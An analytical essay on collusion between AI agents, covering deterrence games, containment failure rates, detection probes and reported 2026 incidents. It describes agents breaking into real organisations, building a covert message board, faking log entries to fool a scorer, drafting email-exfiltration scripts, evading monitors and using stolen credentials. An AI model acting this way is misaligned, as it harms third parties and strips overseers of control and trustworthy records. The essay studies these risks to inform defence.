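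But A and B have different goals, so the best action for one may not be best for the other. They could also agree on every fact without believing that their choices are linked. And if there are many ways to divide the gains, they would have to choose the same one without discussing it.

Copies of a current AI model tend to answer similar questions similarly, although they may have different instructions and information. The idea that separately built AIs will converge on the same way of making decisions is still speculation about much more capable systems.

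### Negotiating faster than the defender

Ruthenis finds the arguments from shared code and similar reasoning plausible but unnecessary. In his view, powerful parties that hate each other often exploit a weaker one together because they communicate better with each other than with it.

He imagines a tribe whose land two industrial nations want to colonise. The nations are old enemies, so a clever member of the tribe offers each help against the other. But the nations' representatives meet far more often with each other than with the tribe, and they understand each other's hints. Each soon realises what the tribe is doing. One uses the tribe's offer to gain an advantage in its talks with the other, which makes the plan less secret and so less valuable. The other then makes a counter-offer, perhaps involving a trade treaty the tribe has never heard of. The nations end up dividing the land between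 them.

Speed might matter in the earlier example, where B can report A's violation and A would pay up to 15 for B's silence. If the defender offers B 11 for a report, A can offer 12 before anyone at the company has read the log. If the defender goes to 13, A can go to 14. Speed alone doesn't help A if the defender opens above 15, because A won't match that. But A and B may know of exchanges the defender doesn't. If A can do something for B that costs A 10 and is worth 20 to B, the defender would have to offer more than 20.

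One critic replied that history doesn't fit this story. European colonial powers often fought each other, and local peoples took sides. The critic argued that in North America the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, and that the choice of allies seems to have mattered. Ruthenis asked how often colonised peoples had ended up better off by playing both sides, and the critic agreed that they generally hadn't. The Cherokee lost most of their land when the United States forced them west in the 1830s. So rivalry between stronger parties can delay a weaker one's defeat or make it less severe, but these cases give little reason to expect it to keep the weaker party in control.

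Another critic objected that software usually handles each request separately and then forgets it. An AI that checks a treatment plan and then a building design, without remembering either or knowing who is asking, has little chance to negotiate with anyone. This is a good reason to build AI systems that way where possible, but the objection applies less to agents that exchange messages while working on one task for days.

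Ruthenis's argument requires the least advanced technology of all the arguments for collusion. Today's agents can already exchange proposals faster than a person can read them. The argument does assume that the agents want something from each other, that the defender can't make them a better offer, and that the defender lets them talk.

### Drexler's case that developers can prevent collusion

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) that developers can readily prevent collusion, even between superintelligent systems that nobody trusts. He objects to treating advanced AI as a group of individuals who might unite against humanity. In his design, AI models compete to propose and criticise plans, and people choose between the plans with advice from other models. Specialised agents carry out the chosen plan, and separate systems monitor the work and report to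 people.

Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier and contrasts each with one that makes it harder. He thinks developers have practical reasons, apart from preventing collusion, to choose the conditions that make it harder.

| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Practical reason to choose the hindrance |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Competing systems produce better answers |
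| It works even if some defect | One defector can ruin it | Any of several critics can expose a bad answer |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims | Proposers and critics have opposed tasks |
| Free communication | Limited channels | Fewer connections mean fewer unwanted dependencies |
| Repeated decisions and visible actions | One-off decisions and limited visibility | An unchanging model gives stable results |
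| Everyone knows these conditions hold | No such shared knowledge | Each system needs only information about its own task |

The conditions reinforce each other, because adding critics helps only if they differ. Suppose each critic has a 10 percent chance of exposing a deceptive plan, and one exposure is enough. Two independent critics would expose it 19 percent of the time, and 20 would expose it 88 percent of the time. But if all 20 were copies that always made the same choice, the chance would still be 10 percent.

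Two similar agents meet several of the conditions that favour collusion. There are only two of them, and they are alike if they run on the same model. They can probably communicate freely if they share a workspace, and a long project gives them repeated dealings. The defender's only advantage is that either agent can ruin the scheme by defecting. A developer could change most of these conditions by using different models, restricting messages and bringing in more critics, but a state facing two foreign companies' agents could change very little.

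Drexler's argument is mainly about systems that answer questions, and it assumes developers can control what information those systems receive. It is less convincing for agents that remember earlier work, use tools and coordinate over many steps, because those features restore the conditions he wants to avoid. He describes how people could build advanced AI, but they may build it differently if agents that communicate freely get more done.

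### The reply from Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement

The supplement compares humans who set AIs against each other to a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths begin in rival factions, and the children reward informers from a treasure chest. This works until the sociopaths can take the chest. Likewise, any reward for reporting can divide A and B only while the defender controls it.

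The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement also argues that using more AIs creates more ways to fail. A monitor has to be capable enough to see through the other AIs' tricks, but not so capable that it is dangerous itself. The AIs may have the most reason to collude when people most need their help, because if they help humans build a superintelligence that reliably serves human interests, any AI with other aims loses its last chance to pursue those aims. In the leniency game, a shared aim worth more than 1.5 to each agent was enough to make silence the best response to silence, and an aim like the one the supplement describes could be worth vastly more.

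An agent might worry that a partner willing to betray humans would betray it too. The supplement responds that nobody thinks a farmer who takes eggs from a hen will steal from the neighbours. AIs could likewise keep their promises to each other while ignoring any they had made to people. This is possible, but an agent would want evidence of whom its partner would refuse to betray, and today's agents have no reliable way to get it.

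The supplement claims that separately trained models can already send each other secret messages. If so, Drexler's limits on communication channels would be harder to enforce than they sound, since even permitted messages could carry hidden ones. But a hidden message only lets the agents propose a deal, and they would still need a reason to believe each other.

Much of the disagreement arises because the supplement and Drexler start with different kinds of AI system. The sociopaths in the supplement's analogy have lasting aims, remember past dealings and can eventually overpower the children, while Drexler wants developers to avoid building anything like them. Companies already sell agents that pursue tasks over long periods, so his safeguards won't arise by default. But the analogy is a poor guide to agents that can't yet take the chest, because a developer that controls the rewards, the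 computers and the messages can still make it worthwhile for an agent to betray its partner.

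## What can containment do when threats do not work?

A developer that controls its agents' computers and messages can also limit what the agents can do. These limits work even if an agent ignores threats, doesn't understand them, or has already made a deal with the other agent. To contain one agent, the developer mainly needs to know how likely a barrier is to fail, but to contain two, it also needs to know whether their barriers tend to fail together and whether either agent could do the harm alone.

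### Two barriers that each fail 5 percent of the time

Suppose A and B each sit behind a barrier, such as a network restriction, that has a 5 percent chance of failing over some period, and that an agent always gets out if its barrier fails. These numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose each agent is held behind a barrier that has a 5 percent chance of failing, and neither failure affects the chance of the other. Some harms need both agents, as when A has access to a server and only B can write the exploit. The risk of such a harm is the chance that both barriers fail, which is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent. If either agent could do the harm alone, one failure is enough, so the risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75 percent. If instead the same flaw opens both barriers, they fail together, and the risk is 5 percent for both kinds of harm.

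If an agent that escapes can release the other, one containment failure is enough to free both, and the risk of a harm that needs both agents rises from 0.25 to 9.75 percent.

| | Harm needs both agents | Either agent is enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Barriers fail independently** | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| **One flaw opens both barriers** | 5% | 5% |
| **Barriers fail independently, but a free agent releases the other** | 9.75% | 9.75% |

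The chance that a free agent can release the other matters even when it is small. If the free agent succeeds half the time, the risk of a harm that needs both agents is 5 percent, and the developer loses everything it gained by keeping the barriers independent. Even a one in ten chance of release raises the risk to 1.2 percent, almost five times the original figure.

### What separation can achieve

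Running the agents on separate infrastructure makes a shared flaw less likely, but it may leave the developer with fewer engineers to work on each system. Suppose two separate barriers would each fail independently 10 percent of the time, while one shared barrier would fail 5 percent of the time. Separation would then cut the risk of a harm that needs both agents from 5 percent to 1 percent, but raise the risk of a harm that either could do alone from 5 percent to 19 percent. A developer should therefore separate its agents if it mainly fears what they could do together, but might prefer one well-tested barrier if it mainly fears what each could do alone.

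Adding layers helps in both cases. With two independent layers around each agent, each failing 5 percent of the time, an agent gets out 0.25 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of the two agents gets out is about 0.5 percent. These figures hold only if the layers don't share a flaw.

Limits on communication make it harder for the agents to arrange a side deal or help each other, and Drexler counts such limits among the conditions that hinder collusion. But a reviewer still has to look at both agents together. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, argues that securing agents one at a time misses secret collusion and attacks whose parts each look innocent. If agent A copies half of a key and agent B copies the other half, a reviewer who reads only A's log may see nothing wrong. A single monitor that reads both logs would catch this, but if that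 monitor fails, both agents go unwatched.

Agents from different developers are less likely to find the same weakness or arrive at the same plan. They can still share a flaw if they run in the same place or behind the same software.

### What the incidents of 2026 showed

In July 2026, Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the access open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using, knew this. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. That fraction combines how often the barrier was missing with how often a model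 then used the gap, so it can't be used in place of the 5 percent in the example.

Irregular was also testing models for other companies. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had broken into a real website from a misconfigured Irregular environment, and that Irregular had told it of related incidents involving other labs. So agents from rival developers were behind the same faulty barrier. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from one another, but says they exploited weaknesses in infrastructure they shared.

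The *Incident Report* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, describes 122 runs of a security challenge in late July. AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. No agent broke out of the isolated machines AISI ran them on.

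The agents nevertheless reached each other through the public internet. One posted messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and instructions for reusing accounts it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another lab's agent had left in public. This is a mild version of one free agent releasing another. It required no side deal, because an agent can use what another has left without promising anything in return. It also means the ten runs can't be counted as ten independent failures.

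These incidents provide little evidence about agents that want to harm their overseers. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and its newest model stopped once it realised that its target was real. AISI can't yet say when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world. But containment is supposed to work whatever an agent believes or wants, so the incidents are still good evidence about barriers.

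OpenAI's own restrictions failed on 20 September. An agent in training, which was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web, found a gap and asked for help from a public chatbot, which was not contained. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) reports that most of its questions contained clues from the agent's task, while four asked for ways to reach the web. The agent didn't get much help. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that it never identified the person it was looking for.

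OpenAI had argued that the training was safe, assuming that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. Monitoring flagged this one within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But an automatic stop OpenAI had expected didn't happen, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI later found other cases, and Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some of them.

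#### Why slow detection matters more with two agents

If one barrier fails and nobody notices, the other may fail before the first is repaired. Suppose each barrier has a 5 percent chance of failing in any month. The chance that both are open at the same time at some point during a year is about 3 percent if the defender repairs every failure by the end of the month, but about 21 percent if failures go unnoticed and stay open.

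The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, but the company found them only in July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. By the end of July it had reached two affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In December, Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control was lagging behind what AI systems can do.

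#### What OpenAI changed

After the September incident, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and all tool use for its most capable models. It added two independent layers of blocking, either of which would have stopped the agent involved, and resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says the new training environment bars internet access, though Exame notes that the infrastructure still has the outside connections it needs to operate.

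OpenAI also set teams of agents to attack the new barriers. With code and hints from its researchers, the agents escaped their isolated environments, reached the internet, and found ways to communicate across the boundaries between tasks. The company fixed the weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. The company's own statement is fairly weak assurance about a determined pair of agents.

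Outside reviewers had also found gaps. On 22 October, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research described an exploit that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had checked the fixes.

On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed another incident. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected the behaviour was a side effect of training the model to resist malicious instructions, but wasn't sure. Barriers are most useful when a developer can't explain why an agent did something, because it then can't easily say which threat would have deterred the agent.

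### Spending on barriers or on punishment

A defender with limited staff has to choose between stopping violations and catching violators. In the numerical game, the agent gains 10 from a violation and loses 15 if punished. Suppose the defender can staff either a review team that catches and punishes 70 percent of violations, or a barrier that stops 80 percent of attempts but leads to no punishment.

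With only the review team, a violation is worth 10 − 10.5 = −0.5, so an agent that responds to threats complies, but one that ignores them violates every time. With the barrier, an attempt is worth 10 × 0.2 = 2, so even an agent that responds to threats tries. The barrier stops four out of five attempts by either kind of agent. The review team is therefore the better choice only if the defender thinks the chance that the agent ignores threats is below 20 percent.

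Adding a second agent strengthens the case for the barrier over review, because one barrier can block both agents while the review team has to divide its time between them. If the team catches each agent only 35 percent of the time, a violation is worth 10 − 5.25 = 4.75 on average, so both agents violate.

Barriers can also fail, because an agent can keep trying. If failure carries no penalty and each attempt has an independent 20 percent chance of success, an agent that makes five attempts has a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's restrictions blocked several of the September agent's requests before it found the gap. A defender should therefore watch for failed attempts and cut off the agent after the first. Detecting a blocked attempt is usually easier than investigating a hidden violation, because the barrier can record what it blocks.

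Barriers also cost money every day, unlike a successful threat, which never has to be carried out. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the controls OpenAI announced in August, before the September incident, would increase the computing needed for some aspects of training by an average of 20 percent. A competitor that skips these controls can train more cheaply.

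OpenAI also had a penalty in place in September. It said that its training had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour, but the behaviour still occurred. This shows why a developer shouldn't remove a barrier just because training penalises attempts to cross it. It doesn't show that threats fail, since a training penalty changes a model gradually and the agent may not have known about it.

### When tighter limits give both agents a reason to cooperate

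Two agents hindered by the same limit share an interest in removing it, even if neither resents it, because each could do its task better without it. In some of the AISI runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within bounds. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, though some agents broke them even when they had the instructions they needed.

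This could undermine an offer of leniency, which works less well when the agents share an aim that succeeds only if both stay silent. Removing a limit can be such an aim. In the earlier leniency game, if a limit lowers each agent's payoff by 2, an agent stays silent only when it is at least about 86 percent sure that the other will too. If the limit lowers each payoff by 6, the agent needs to be only a little over 40 percent sure.

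Tighter limits can make two agents less able to act but also harder to turn against each other. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much the limits reduce the chance that a joint violation succeeds. The worst choice is a limit that heavily burdens both agents and that they could remove by working together.

The developer can weaken the agents' motive to get around a limit by safely providing what it takes away. OpenAI's stored copy of the web was meant to do this, but the September agent began looking for other routes after its search tool returned irrelevant results, so a poor substitute may leave much of the motive in place. The developer could also tighten the limits on A alone. B would then gain nothing directly from removing them, though A might still offer B something in return for help.

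### What a state can do

A state usually depends on barriers that someone else has built, and two owners may have built them very differently. Suppose owner A's barrier fails 5 percent of the time and owner B's fails 20 percent. If either agent could do the harm alone, the risk is 24 percent. Cutting A's failure rate to 1 percent would lower the risk to about 21 percent, while halving B's would lower it to 14.5 percent. The state should concentrate on the weaker owner, even if that owner is abroad and hard to influence.

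If harm needs both agents, the risk is only 1 percent, and halving either failure rate halves that risk. The state can then protect itself fairly well by working on whichever owner it can reach. This assumes that the agent behind the better barrier stays contained even if the other gets out and tries to release it.

Inspection helps because the owner may not know that its barrier has failed, or may be slow to tell anyone. Mediafax reports that on 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal while researching public spending on medicines. OpenAI found out on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The authorities said the agent had not reached individuals' personal data. Inspectors could test whether a company's barriers hold, whether its monitoring works and how long it takes to stop an agent.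 But inspectors who run powerful agents must contain them too, as AISI discovered.

Restricting computing power can limit how many copies of an agent run, or prevent an owner from training a stronger one. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. These limits apply regardless of what the agent wants, but they take effect slowly and do little to contain an agent that already has the computers it needs.

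A state can also order an agent's owner to act. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand that a company restrict or withdraw a general-purpose AI model, and to fine it for refusing. Taking a model off the market doesn't necessarily stop an agent running inside the company, and the OpenAI incident of September occurred during internal use. An order also works only if the owner can still stop the agent.

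#### Agreements with the other agent's host

If the other agent runs abroad, the state may need an agreement with the country that hosts it. Suppose two states host one agent each, and either agent could do damage of 100 to each state. Each agent's barriers fail 5 percent of the time, independently of the other's. A state loses 6 by pausing its own agent.

| | Other state runs its agent | Other state pauses |
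|---|---|---|
| **Run** | lose 9.75 | lose 5 |
| **Pause** | lose 11 | lose 6 |

Each state does better by running its agent whatever the other does, but both would lose less if both paused. An agreement to pause would therefore help, but each state would have a reason to cheat, so they would need inspections or some other way to check compliance. Each state would pause without an agreement if the loss from pausing were below 4.75, and even a fully reliable agreement wouldn't be worth signing if that loss were above 9.75.

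If harm requires both agents, either state can remove the whole risk by pausing, but each would prefer that the other do so.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter each other with threats of sabotage, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state seemed close to building AI that would let it dominate the others, or close to losing control of such AI, its rivals would disable the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on the training process and, in the extreme, bomb the data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back. To keep such a conflict limited, the paper recommends that states build data centres away from cities and make clear how they would escalate.

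Threatening to sabotage a state's project deters mainly by denial, because sabotage would take away what the project would have brought. Nuclear deterrence instead threatens a terrible punishment after an attack. Suppose a project costs 50 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. The threat deters the state only if sabotage has a better than even chance of working.

The threat targets governments and companies, since they decide whether to build the system and can abandon it. It does much less to make an agent inside the data centre behave well. If a rival would bomb the data centre because of what the owner is building, the agent faces the same danger whether or not it complies, so *p* − *q* is zero. An agent that foresaw the attack might have a new reason to copy itself elsewhere. The threat could still restrain agents indirectly, by persuading their owners to build weaker ones or contain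 them better.

Critics doubt that MAIM would restrain the owners either. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued in 2025 that the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while a state relying on MAIM would have to strike first on an uncertain estimate of a rival's progress. That strike might start a war. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also doubted that states could see enough of each other's progress or agree on what should trigger an attack. An attack might only delay a project whose owner had copies of the model and other data centres.

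Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never required perfect intelligence or precisely drawn lines. That is a fair answer to the demand for certainty, but vague lines are more dangerous when the threatened response is a first strike. If the two agents were in rival countries, A might also be able to get its host state to destroy B's data centre by planting evidence that B's owner was about to cross a line. A could do this without making a deal or attacking B itself.

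## What have AI agents done when they could act together?

The games in earlier sections use invented payoffs, and real agents may behave differently. The best-documented case of AI agents acting together is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examine its records for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and the reasons they gave. OpenAI paid nothing for the report beyond free use of its models, but it could remove confidential details before publication.

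### How isolated agents found each other

In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. The instructions prohibited any other method. But the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw, so the task was impossible for many agents.

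OpenAI ran the agents separately, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store. One agent with an impossible task noticed that it could create folders there and that other agents could see the folder names. It created a folder and used the name to ask for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages this way. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

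OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the company's models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased an earlier board. Agents had a new one running two days later.

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the unreleased model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and says the models ran with reduced safeguards.

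### Why they attacked Hugging Face

Within hours, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could compute the right answer without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't obtained the flag by breaking in. Hundreds of them therefore worked on deceiving the scorer, although OpenAI ran no such check and they could have passed by submitting the computed flag.

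The attack grew out of this work. Agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next morning, it found a way to make the company's servers reveal private files, and that afternoon another agent ran its own code on them.

The investigators had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list the reasons each agent gave. An agent could give several reasons.

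| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **Information about the scorer, or access to it** | 97 |
| **Solutions, or records of other runs** | 89 |
| **Shared infrastructure or credentials** | 66 |
| **Seeing what they could find** | 44 |
| **An assignment from another agent** | 25 |
| **Resetting the software they had to break into** | 25 |
| **Helping other agents** | 21 |

About 60 of the agents acted mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or other runs. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. Many agents had already concluded that their task had no legitimate answer, so Fortune's (2026) July report that the agents were looking for answers to the test is only partly right.

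### Who joined and who didn't

The figure of 1,200 is fairly reliable. OpenAI searched its transcripts for the board's location in the store and found 1,196 agents that had used the board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and had an AI model look for who wrote each one. The model traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and six more to a likely author.

The figure of about 700 attackers is less certain. It comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, which read every transcript and judged whether the agent had attacked Hugging Face or clearly prepared to, for instance by searching for credentials. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that took part. The investigators didn't catch it lying but say they can't rule that out.

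Some of the other 500 or so agents had finished before the attack began, so they didn't all refuse to join. Participation is better measured among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. More than 90 percent of them joined, though some may have helped only briefly. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and took no part in it. Another kept using stolen credentials but wouldn't delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed it dropped it.

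The 90 percent figure applies only to agents that had found the board and stayed on it. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6 percent of the agents OpenAI launched used the board. Most of the others may never have found it, so nobody knows how many would have joined. Agents with impossible tasks were also more likely to look for a way to cheat, so the board's users are a poor sample of agents in general.

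No agent told a human, and the investigators' search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some decided it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. One agent raised an alarm about an exposed key, but on the message board. This is weak evidence about leniency, which can work only if agents know where to report and expect to gain from it.

### Cooperation without a bargain

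The Hugging Face agents' interests overlapped almost completely. They came from one developer, nearly all ran on the same model, and they had similar tasks with the same scoring. A trick that fooled the scorer for one agent would have helped them all, so they had no gains to divide. They could act as one opponent without making a deal, as two agents with identical interests could. They mostly shared information without asking for anything in return, and the investigators found only a few explicit trades.

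The agents' interests did diverge over who should take risks. Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them. Agents that still had plenty of time recruited others to run these experiments. The recruits had little time left, or had already seen the computed flag and so expected to fail. This is much like the earlier example in which B pays A to take the blame because A will soon be retired, except that the recruits got nothing in return.

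Some recruits hesitated. One promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, and the recruit's reasoning suggests that it went ahead. The agent that first proposed leaving hidden scripts to report on the scorer deleted its own script minutes before submitting its task, because it thought the risk to its result outweighed the benefit to the others.

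The agents also had trouble knowing who they were talking to. On 13 July, one of them accidentally posted in another's name, and agents began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Two agents would need to know who made a promise before they could hold each other to a deal. A signature can show that, but not whether the sender will keep the promise.

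On this board, agents sometimes urged others to end their runs early because the information would help everyone else. This is the reverse of the common worry that AI agents will protect one another from shutdown. Any loyalty they had was to the shared project and didn't extend to keeping each other running.

### A threat with nothing behind it

The instructions did include a threat that an agent would fail if it used any method but the specified one. But this threat had almost no force when the task was impossible, because the agent expected to fail anyway. In the earlier condition for deterrence, *q* was close to 1, so *p* − *q* was close to zero.

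Agents that still had a chance of passing were more careful. Some warned newcomers not to look at the computed flag, since seeing it might disqualify them. When an agent with a clean record asked to try an untested trick, the agent that had developed the trick advised against it. This behavior is consistent with agents weighing a penalty by what they still have to lose.

Because the agents expected a check, they also had a reason to tamper with the evidence. They developed ways to make the record show one command while the computer ran another, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contain faked entries. The faked entries that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the steps that set them up remained visible. The agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, and they very rarely discussed hiding anything from people. But the same technique could mislead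 a developer that relies on logs to work out which agent broke the rules.

### Were the agents only doing their job?

Many of the agents knew that they were breaking the rules. One wrote that attacking outside infrastructure was "outside intended scope", then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Fortune's article says instead that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was only completing a task. It quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Nothing in the later report suggests that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face.

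The agents' apparent altruism may have been obedience. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in some situations, and they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. That would be partly good news, because a developer could train agents to obey only certain senders. But it would also mean that a single agent with its own aims could recruit many others just by asking. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

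The talk of sacrifice and "the collective" may also come from stories in the training data. An agent that breaks into a company while playing a role does the same damage as one that means it. The distinction matters more for predicting what an agent will do, since one playing a role might behave quite differently in a setting that suggested another role.

The safeguards were unusually weak, too. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the guardrails it uses in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The outside investigators didn't assess that claim.

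### Giving two agents a private channel

The Hugging Face agents made their own way to communicate. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave two agents in a group a channel that the others couldn't see, and studied how it affected the rest of the group. All the agents share a task, such as dividing up software jobs or transferring patients between hospitals. They discuss it together for a few rounds, and then each makes its choices once.

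The researchers measure collusion partly by regret, which is how much the two agents' choices lower the group's score. They compare the score the group gets when everyone works normally with the score it gets from the pair's actual choices, holding the other agents' choices fixed. If the group would normally score 100 and the pair's choices bring it down to 88, the regret is 12. The researchers also have a language model read the conversations and judge whether the pair is colluding.

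The framework allows for interests that overlap to any degree. An agent gives weight λ to a hidden goal that it shares with its partner and weight 1 − λ to the group's goal. Suppose one choice is worth 10 to the group and nothing to the pair, while another is worth 6 to the group and 8 to the pair. The agent prefers the second when 6(1 − λ) + 8λ exceeds 10(1 − λ), that is, when λ is above one third. The researchers can't set λ directly, so they describe the hidden goal in the prompt and infer λ from the agent's behaviour.

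The paper reports that most of the nineteen models tested showed some tendency to collude once two agents had a secret channel, even when the agents were given no hidden goal. It calls this unprompted collusion. It also reports "collusion on paper", in which agents planned to collude but often made choices that didn't carry out the plan.

The first result may be less alarming than it sounds. In one example of unprompted collusion, from a classroom task, an agent privately claims a job that suits it and suggests that its partner take a different one to avoid duplicating work. Colleagues often do this without harming anyone. In the matching example, where researchers had prompted the agents to collude, the agent plans a prank on the teacher and wants to leave the heavy work to others. A drop in the group's score is better evidence of collusion than the wording of such messages, but confusion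 or poor planning can also lower the score.

Giving models a secret channel may itself suggest to them that they should have secrets. Nakamura and colleagues reply that it represents the private side channels real systems often have, and the Hugging Face agents did build one for themselves. The researchers didn't directly measure whether the models knew they were being tested.

Each agent acts only once, so neither can punish the other for breaking an agreement. This could explain why agents planned in their messages to collude but didn't act on those plans. The researchers suggest other possible causes, including poor coordination and plans that were too difficult to carry out. Whatever the cause, a defender that read only the messages might punish agents for plans they never carried out, while one that looked only at actions would miss the attempts to collude.

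### Looking for collusion inside the models

Reading agents' messages is of little use to a defender if the agents never mention what they are doing. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of collusion in the models' internal activity. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take the numbers a model computes as it works and give each agent a suspicion score. They combined these scores to judge whether any subset of the agents was colluding.

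The researchers trained the probes on committee discussions in which some agents had been told to collude, using 50 scenarios and four models with public weights. Then they tested the probes on different tasks. In one, an agent playing blackjack passes information about the cards through moves that everyone can see. For each model, the best method ranked a colluding group above an innocent one 99 to 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Sonnet, given transcripts and a few examples from the committee discussions, caught only 11 of 20 colluding groups. Monitors that had seen examples of the signalling code did better, so a defender that already knows the code may not need probes.

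Rose and colleagues found that the probes' success carried over only partly to environments other researchers had built, where agents colluded without being told to. In one of these environments, agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Transcripts are therefore least useful for detecting collusion in the cases where probes are also less reliable.

Even a good ranking isn't enough for a defender to decide when to punish. Suppose a probe catches 90 percent of collusive episodes and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of innocent ones. If only 1 percent of episodes are collusive, about 15 percent of alarms are correct, far below the 75 percent certainty the defender needed in the earlier attribution example. An alarm would justify investigating, but not retraining both agents. Rose and colleagues also cite a later study by Das and colleagues in which agents knew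 they were being monitored. The probes still ranked colluding groups well, but the share they caught at a fixed alarm level could fall sharply.

Two agents are an easier case than many because they can form only one coalition, while a group of ten can form 1,013 coalitions of two or more agents. Rose and colleagues found that no single way of combining the scores was best for every task. Even with two agents, the defender needs access to the inner workings of both. A developer has that access to its own models, but a state facing two foreign companies probably doesn't.

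### Sellers that keep prices high

Price-setting is closer to partial overlap. Two sellers both gain if prices stay high, but each gains more in the short run by undercutting the other. Suppose each earns 10 per round if both charge a high price and 6 if both charge a low one, while a seller that undercuts earns 14 and leaves its rival with 2. If undercutting once means low prices from then on, the seller that undercuts earns 4 more now and 4 less in every later round. Keeping prices high is then an equilibrium if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. The sellers don't have to discuss it, so a defender who reads all their messages might find nothing.

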